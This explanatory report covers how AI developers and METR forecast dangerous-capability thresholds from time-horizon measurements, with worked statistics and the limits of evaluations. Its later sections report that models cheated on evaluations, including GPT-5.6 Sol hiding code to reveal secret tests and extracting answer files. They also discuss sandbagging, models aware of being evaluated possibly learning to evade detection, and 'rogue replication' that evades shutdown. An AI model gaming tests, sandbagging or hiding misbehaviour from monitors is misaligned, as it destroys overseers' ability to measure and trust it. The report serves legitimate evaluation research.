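# Forecasting when AI systems will cross dangerous-capability thresholds that cannot be tested, and how to report the uncertainty

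## What does it mean to forecast a threshold that cannot be tested?

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have published lists of abilities they consider dangerous, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. They have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a system acquires one of these abilities. A *capability threshold* is the stated level of ability at which a system needs stronger safeguards or work on it must halt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such a promise an "if-then" commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level, then stricter protection against misuse and theft must be in place.

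Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that such protection can take a lot of preparation and even new invention. A developer who waits for proof that a system has crossed the threshold will therefore often be late. The developer needs a forecast, which is a judgement of whether the present system has reached the threshold or when a later one will. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to secure some lead time through a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin in the scale of training between the model under test and one that might be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its log of changes to that policy that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and had used observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026).

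Evidence usually comes from outside the *threshold regime*, the range of ability, scale or conditions in which the crossing would happen. In the cases this report considers, nobody has test results from inside that range.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs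 them during development. All of these levels are based on OpenAI's notion of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company places at Critical in cybersecurity.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research when AI doubles the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, compared with the 2018–2024 rate. One of Google's thresholds, as Karnofsky quoted it in December 2024, was a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

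All of these describe effects in the world, not test scores, so someone has to decide which score would correspond to "meaningful help". The wording also changes. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too. A forecast may be impossible to score later if it does not name the version of the threshold it refers to.

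A *risk threshold*, by contrast, is the highest probability of a given level of harm that people are prepared to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws this distinction and gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant-year. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a system may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

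Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. They would use risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. They call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what means they have, and how well society has prepared. Training compute is an even cruder proxy, but anyone can measure it and project it early, which is why the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to single out models for closer scrutiny. The quantities that are easiest to forecast are therefore the least directly tied to harm, and a forecast that a model will cross a capability threshold in 2028 does not imply that a catastrophe will happen that year.

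### Why there are no results from the threshold regime

Sometimes a threshold cannot be tested because the system does not exist yet. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with Anthropic's report, dated one day earlier, on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In that report, the company wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns future models, which nobody can test yet, rather than the released one.

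In other cases the model exists, but the decisive test would be harmful or illegal. Fully testing whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon would require the novice to build one, and fully testing attacks on critical infrastructure would require breaking into it. Evaluators therefore use *proxies*, measurable results that stand in for the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common ways to get them. Evaluators can compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. They can test for a single skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. Or they can have novices carry out a harmless imitation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare the success rates.

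The last method comes closest to what Karnofsky calls a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as guiding an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. He argues that if a model fails an easy test that it would have to pass on the way to the hard one, that is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, but passing the easy test shows very little. If a model passes the limit eval itself, evaluators have no practical way to find out more, and Karnofsky thinks they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

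A *task suite*, the fixed set of tasks on which evaluators test models, can also run out of hard tasks. Once a model solves nearly all of them, its failures no longer show where its ability ends. The best-known case comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks that take a skilled person between about one second and about 30 hours. It then extended the trend to tasks of one working month (167 hours), more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite.

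Lastly, tests cover far fewer uses than deployment does, and under different conditions. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, or roughly 1,360 runs per model. If a dangerous output appeared once in 100,000 attempts, a test of that size would have about a 1.4% chance of producing it at least once. Their tasks were also tidier than much real work, and models did worse on the "messier" ones. Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into *elicitation*, which means bringing out the best performance a model is capable of. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI also lists the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use, and proposes either putting more effort into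 elicitation or assuming a cautious upper bound.

### The four links in every forecast

Every forecast of this kind has four parts: the capability level measured today, the rate at which that level changes, the level at which danger begins, and the step from dangerous ability to actual harm. A forecaster who leaves one of these out of the write-up has still assumed a value for it.

Today's level has the most data behind it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, normally 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. To estimate how long each task takes humans, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Even so, human time is an imprecise measure. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

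Other proxies change more smoothly but are less directly related to the danger. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

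There are also data on the rate of change, but only for the past. From models released between 2019 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models doubles every 207 days, a period called the *doubling time*. That rate may not hold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

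The level at which danger begins is mostly a matter of judgement. When Anthropic first wrote of AI doubling the rate of progress, this could mean that capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and the company had to explain that it meant the former. Neither reading is tied to a particular time horizon or test score. Some definitions can be met only after the fact. For example, one of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has admitted to investors that it did not always notice at once when its model development sped up, and that it may fail to notice in time again.

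Forecasters have the least data on the step from ability to harm. Analysts can study past catastrophes and ask how the risk would change if more people were capable of causing one. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that no such analysis of his candidate thresholds had yet been published as an in-depth report. Koessler and colleagues observed the same year that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was.

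### A small worked example

The statistical terms are easiest to see on invented numbers. Suppose that the best model today has a time horizon of 10 hours, and that someone has placed the threshold at 160 hours, about a month of work. Kwa and colleagues fit the horizon with the formula

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's horizon, β a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On a task of exactly 10 hours the bracket is zero and p is 50%. In their data the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter, so this model would reliably manage only tasks of about two hours. A threshold in hours therefore has to come with a success rate.

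From 10 hours to 160 is four doublings. At 207 days each, the crossing lies 828 days away, or about 27 months.

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, provided the statistical model is right. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, so four doublings would take 22 to 32 months. That range covers uncertainty about the trend line, but individual models land above or below the line. A *prediction interval* is a range for a future observation, so it includes this scatter too. If 95% of models fall within one doubling (a factor of two) of the line, and this scatter is independent of the error in the trend, the range for a single model widens to roughly 19 to 36 months.

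*Coverage* is the share of stated ranges that contain the actual outcome. A forecaster whose 95% ranges contain the outcome 70 times in 100 has 70% coverage, so the ranges are too narrow. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and a threshold that the field crosses once provides only one such forecast.

Both intervals above assume a single steady trend since 2019. Using only AI models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days. If that faster rate continues, the crossing comes after 19 months, before the confidence interval begins. Such a change in the rate of progress, called a *trend break*, could also happen in the future, and past data cannot show it. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which forecasting model is right, rather than about the parameter values within one model. An interval computed within one model leaves it out.

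A *weakly identified parameter* is a quantity for which very different values fit the available data about equally well. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 207 days. The four doublings then take 23 months instead of 27, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. Ten doublings, however, take 3.7 years instead of 5.7. So a forecaster could fit the record about equally well with or without the shrinkage, but the two fits would give quite different dates.

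The level at which danger begins is even harder to establish. Every result in the example comes from a model well below 160 hours, and would have been the same whether danger began at 40 hours or at 1,000.

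## How precisely is today's model measured near the limit of the tests?

The worked example assumed that today's best model has a time horizon of exactly 10 hours. Real estimates are much less precise, and METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom. At one doubling every 207 days, the best models would need roughly two years to get from the bottom to the top, so uncertainty about the starting point alone can shift a forecast by that much.

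### From passes and failures to hours

METR's current task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then finds the horizon h and the slope β that make these results most probable under the logistic formula from the worked example. METR groups closely similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a few large families don't dominate the result.

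Solving the formula for t (with natural logarithms) gives the length of task that the model completes with probability p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% this is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β = 1 and about a tenth if β = 0.6. METR's announcement *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon* reported horizons for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β just under 0.6.

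The same two numbers describe the whole curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) points out that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern when they refitted METR's data for 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about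 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and a better estimate requires more tasks.

### Why the range widens for the best models

To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model nearly always passes and many that it nearly always fails. The current suite has few tasks that the best models nearly always fail, and none longer than 30 hours. When METR introduced the suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

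Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note for METR, is the most detailed study of how this affects the estimates. Its figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which again gives a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task and a 10% chance of completing a task of about 480 hours. Most of the lower half of the curve therefore covers task lengths for which METR has no tasks, so results on shorter tasks and the curve's assumed shape determine that part.

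Passing more easy tasks can lower a model's measured 50% horizon. When Barry altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so any failure there weighs heavily on the fit. A failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the curve predicts 99.9% success, but 1 in 10 if it predicts 90%. Easy failures therefore favor a flatter curve, which also falls to 50% at a longer task length. With those failures gone, the best-fitting curve was much steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

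A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, a standard statistical technique called regularisation that had no good justification here. The penalty flattened every curve, which slightly lowered the 50% horizon estimates for weak models and raised them for strong ones. When METR removed it, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

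Even with correct code, the estimate depends on which curve is fitted. Barry tried eleven other methods, including one that capped success at 99.5% even on the easiest tasks and several that assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Barry then left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours rather than 12.

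Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better, and they improved on it by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In their fit, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This flat stretch affects older models, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. More important for a distant threshold, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay roughly linear beyond 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would let a model go from 30 hours to 160 with only a small gain in ability, while a steep stretch would require a large one.

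### What the published interval includes

METR computes its confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*. It randomly draws task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further upwards than downwards because some draws include hardly any of the few long tasks that the model fails, which makes the fitted horizon extremely large.

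The interval therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty. But every random draw uses the same human times, type of curve and scoring.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | 5.3 to 66 hours | Yes |
| Leaving out the public tasks | From 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | Partly |
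| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower; anything from 0 to 60% is possible | No |
| The regularisation mistake | Up to 20% too high for recent models, until March 2026 | No |

The public tasks make up about 15% of the suite. Their descriptions and solutions are on the internet, so a model might have seen them in training. Removing them makes little difference to most models' horizons, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Barry thinks the high scores are probably genuine and that the episode shows how much a few tasks can change a model's measured horizon.

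The human times are also uncertain. METR usually pays several professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of 4. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people.

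These errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest tend to be those whose length METR has overestimated. To estimate by how much, Barry added artificial noise to the human times, recorded how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, the horizon of Opus 4.6 came out 25 to 40% lower. Barry warns against relying on these numbers, because the method extrapolates into a range without data. As a simpler check, Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

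Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within the published interval. Each change does so on its own, but nearly all of them lower the estimate. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise gives an estimate right at the bottom of the interval, between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes depending on the curve. On this evidence, the true figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be below 12 hours than above it, even though most of the interval is above 12 hours.

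### Claude Mythos Preview and the gap in the record

In May 2026 METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" doesn't mean that METR had ruled out anything shorter, since the interval begins at 8.5 hours. On the same day METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current test suite.

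The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely, but that doesn't mean the two models are equal. Kwa explains that comparing models directly is somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. He still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

By mid-August METR had added no later model to the tracker, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a horizon. METR has limited staff and doesn't promise complete coverage. It also publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. That rule tends to exclude models that are too strong for the suite, so when forecasters fit a trend to the published horizons, the missing points are probably not a random sample.

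Other suites have run into the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, so the testers could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour. These horizons are far shorter than METR's, so the problem isn't limited to long tasks.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

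A larger problem in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software.

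METR's standard rule is to count these attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. Counting them as successes gives an estimate above 270 hours, nine times the length of the longest task. The fitted curve then stays above 50% across the whole suite, so the point where it crosses 50% is entirely extrapolated.

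Changing how cheating attempts are scored moves the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the interval under the standard rule spans a factor of 8. More tasks would narrow the interval but would not settle which rule is right, because that depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure avoids crediting the model with skills it lacks, but is less cautious for a safety threshold because it can make a capable model look weak. If the threshold concerns cyberattacks, finding a hole in the test environment is also some evidence of the dangerous ability.

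All three figures also depend on which cheating METR catches. It searches the records with language models and keywords, and several people review the attempts this finds. METR says the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, but a failure may reflect either a lack of ability or poor elicitation.

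Even a lower bound holds only for the kind of task tested, and METR's tasks are tidier than most work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of its research tasks that take two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. By that measure, the 50% horizon is below four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons projected from METR's suite are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

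Part of this gap arises because METR times outsiders, who are much slower than insiders, so an hour in METR's measurements represents less work than an hour at OpenAI. But Naam has a point that success on a tidy test doesn't establish the same ability in messy work. Kwa also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

METR does judge upper limits, but not from the suite alone. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 reached 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said in its announcement that it would be surprised if the true horizon were over 20 hours, citing its experience with the model and the model's results on other tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals in software and research,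 could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

These conclusions seem reasonable, but their assumptions could be wrong. The appeal to the trend is the weakest part, because a developer checking whether a model has crossed a threshold early is worried about a break in the trend, and the argument assumes there hasn't been one. Other benchmarks are better evidence, though many have the same limits as METR's suite, and here the results came from the company whose model METR was judging. Records of real work could be more useful. If a company's researchers use a model every day, have every reason to get the most out of it, and still have to finish most of the longer tasks themselves, the model probably can't replace them. However, that is evidence about AI research and is of little use for assessing biological weapons risks.

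It also helps that METR's claim was modest. METR doesn't have to know whether a model's horizon is 11 hours or 40 to say that the model can't yet run AI research by itself. The same evidence would be much less convincing if the threshold were a horizon of 30 hours. Barnett and Thiergart are right that test results alone don't yield an upper bound, but a bound with stated assumptions can still be useful if it leaves a wide margin and others can check the assumptions.

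All such bounds assume that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which would look the same as a lack of ability in a table of passes and failures. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Its cheating would have raised its scores, which is some evidence that it did not deliberately fail the tasks where it cheated, but no evidence about the tasks it simply failed.

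METR could read the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI avoids training against so that its models don't learn to hide their intentions. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

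### What a better suite would need, and what it would cost

Evaluators need tasks much longer than 160 hours to measure a model with a horizon near 160 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

Human attempts at the tasks are a large part of the expense. Suppose evaluators want just 30 tasks of 160 hours each, with four successful human attempts at each task. Those attempts would take 19,200 hours of skilled work, more than seven times the total that METR's original paper collected. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere, they would cost about $2.9 million, not counting failed or abandoned attempts.

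Measuring horizons at higher reliability costs even more. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. With one human attempt per task, a band of 160-hour tasks would take 48,000 hours of work and cost about $7.2 million.

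Testing the models themselves takes less staff time, but METR says that a full evaluation of around 1,000 runs still takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check for cheating.

Another approach is to replace passes and failures with a score that has no obvious maximum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR compared how much people and AI agents spend to achieve the same speedup. The budget at which both do equally well is the "expenditure horizon", and below it the agent is the better value. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Models are less likely to reach the top of this kind of test,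 since a stronger model can go on improving the record, but so far it covers one project in one field.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest suite, which also goes beyond passes and failures. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these give evaluators something current models still fail, but every answer requires expert time.

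Longer tasks alone would help only temporarily. Newsroom America notes that METR's earlier chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. At that pace, a test suite whose tasks reached 240 hours instead of 30 would stay ahead of the best models for about one extra year.

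## How is a crossing forecast from results below the threshold, and how have such forecasts fared?

Measuring today's model gives a forecaster only a starting point. METR's November 2025 report, *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, is a detailed public example of the steps that follow. METR wanted to know whether any model OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could carry out what METR calls "rogue replication", which means acquiring and keeping the resources it needs to run independently of people while evading shutdown. METR concluded that, on current trends, the speedup was unlikely and rogue replication very unlikely. It also published the number behind that conclusion, so anyone can now compare the forecast with what happened.

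### METR's projection, step by step

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project this forward, it needed to know how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing.

METR used bootstrapping to estimate the current horizon and the growth rate together, so each random draw from its data gave a value for both. This matters because the errors in the two estimates are related. If a draw leaves out tasks that recent models fail, the newest model looks stronger and the growth leading up to it looks faster. Separate draws would often pair a high current horizon with an average growth rate, which would make the top of the forecast range too low.

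In each draw, METR then projected the horizon forward as if GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had existed 60 days before its release, because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. Its newest internal models would then be more capable than the public record suggests. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about such internal use. The shift raises the projected horizon by about 22% if horizons double every 207 days, and by almost 60% if they double every 90 days.

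Finally, for each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, the value that only 2.5% of the draws exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR called it a worst-case estimate, although it is only the top of a 95% interval.

The bound of 13 hours 25 minutes allows for unusually fast growth or for a badly underestimated model, but not for much of both. Mid-April was about 147 days after the release, or 207 days with the shift. Reaching the bound from 2 hours 42 minutes in 207 days takes 2.3 doublings, or one every 90 days. If the model's true horizon was already 5 hours 50 minutes, one doubling every 172 days is enough. As METR describes it, the procedure also has no separate term for the scatter of individual models around their trend, so the result is closer to a confidence interval than a prediction interval.

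The forecast also depends heavily on how the starting point is scored. METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and had identified 7 tasks that seemed broken. When it counted the cheating runs as successes and removed those tasks, the model's horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. The top of that interval, for a model that already existed, is higher than the bound METR projected for five months later.

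METR's conclusion allowed for an upper bound higher than 13 hours 25 minutes. It believed that most ways of extrapolating the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it argued that even a 20-hour model would be unlikely to pose either danger. Growth from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours would take about four months at one doubling every 207 days, but less than two months at one every 90 days.

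### What METR had to take on trust

Some of the assumptions came from OpenAI, which told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If these statements were false, METR's starting point could be too low.

OpenAI also said that the measured capabilities fit the trend it expected from growth in effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true and did not verify them independently. Outsiders can follow the steps that lead to 13 hours 25 minutes, but they have to take part of the case for 20 hours on trust.

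The forecast also assumed that the trend would not break, though METR wrote that it could not rule out a break, for example after an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. This assumption makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The problem was worse in METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5, which covered only "incremental" development, defined as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A bigger jump would have fallen outside that forecast instead of contradicting it. METR recognised this circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months. But it didn't say how large a breakthrough or compute increase would have to be to count as exceptional, so an unexpectedly large jump could still be treated as an exception to the forecast.

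Past data give a rough idea of how often trends break. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Growth in Epoch's own index of benchmark scores sped up by 90% in April of that year. One break in METR's roughly seven-year series would mean about a 7% chance of a break in any half-year, nearly three times the 2.5% that METR's percentile leaves out. A single event is a very weak basis for a rate, but it suggests that the possibility of a trend break, which METR set aside, was at least as important as the one it calculated.

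In METR's favour, a speed-up like the one in its own series would not have taken OpenAI past 20 hours. If the doubling time had fallen from 207 days to 148 (40% faster growth), a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to about 7 hours over METR's 207 days. A horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes would have grown to about 15 hours, which is above 13 hours 25 minutes but still short of 20. To reach 20 hours from the measured starting point, OpenAI would have needed its horizon to double roughly every 72 days.

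### What METR measured afterwards

The projection applied to OpenAI's models. METR's later estimates for those models, and for Anthropic's strongest models of the same period, are below.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, METR's standard scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min, on the old task suite |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min, before the March correction |
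| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min, before the March correction |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | At least 16 h |

The highest estimate for any of OpenAI's measured models was about half of the projected bound of 13 hours 25 minutes and about a third of the 20-hour bound.

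The result is less clear if cheating counts as success. Smith, in an article labelled as AI-generated, reported that GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours depends on treating attempts to game the tests as failures. Counting them as successes gives about 13 hours, only slightly below the bound. METR notes on its tracker that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next major model, has no published horizon.

METR also meant the projection to cover models that OpenAI was using only internally, which outsiders learn about only later, through public releases. METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and its method assumes that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, in late April. The model's 11.3 hours under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, is within the bound, but the other two ways of scoring its cheating put it far above. The bound therefore held for the models METR had measured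 by April, and probably for OpenAI's internal models too if cheating counts as failure.

Another complication is that METR changed its task suite in the meantime. In January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It also moved to different testing software, though this had a relatively small effect. On the new suite, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two old versions of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably represent a slightly different mix of difficulty, so a one-hour horizon on the new suite isn't quite equivalent to a one-hour horizon on the old one.

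Those two recent models give a range rather than an exact conversion. Raising 13 hours 25 minutes by 11% gives about 15 hours, and raising it by 55% gives about 21. In March, METR corrected its fitting code, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, so the November bound would be between 12 and 21 hours on today's scale. Under standard scoring, OpenAI's public models remain far below even 12 hours.

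### Anthropic's models grew faster

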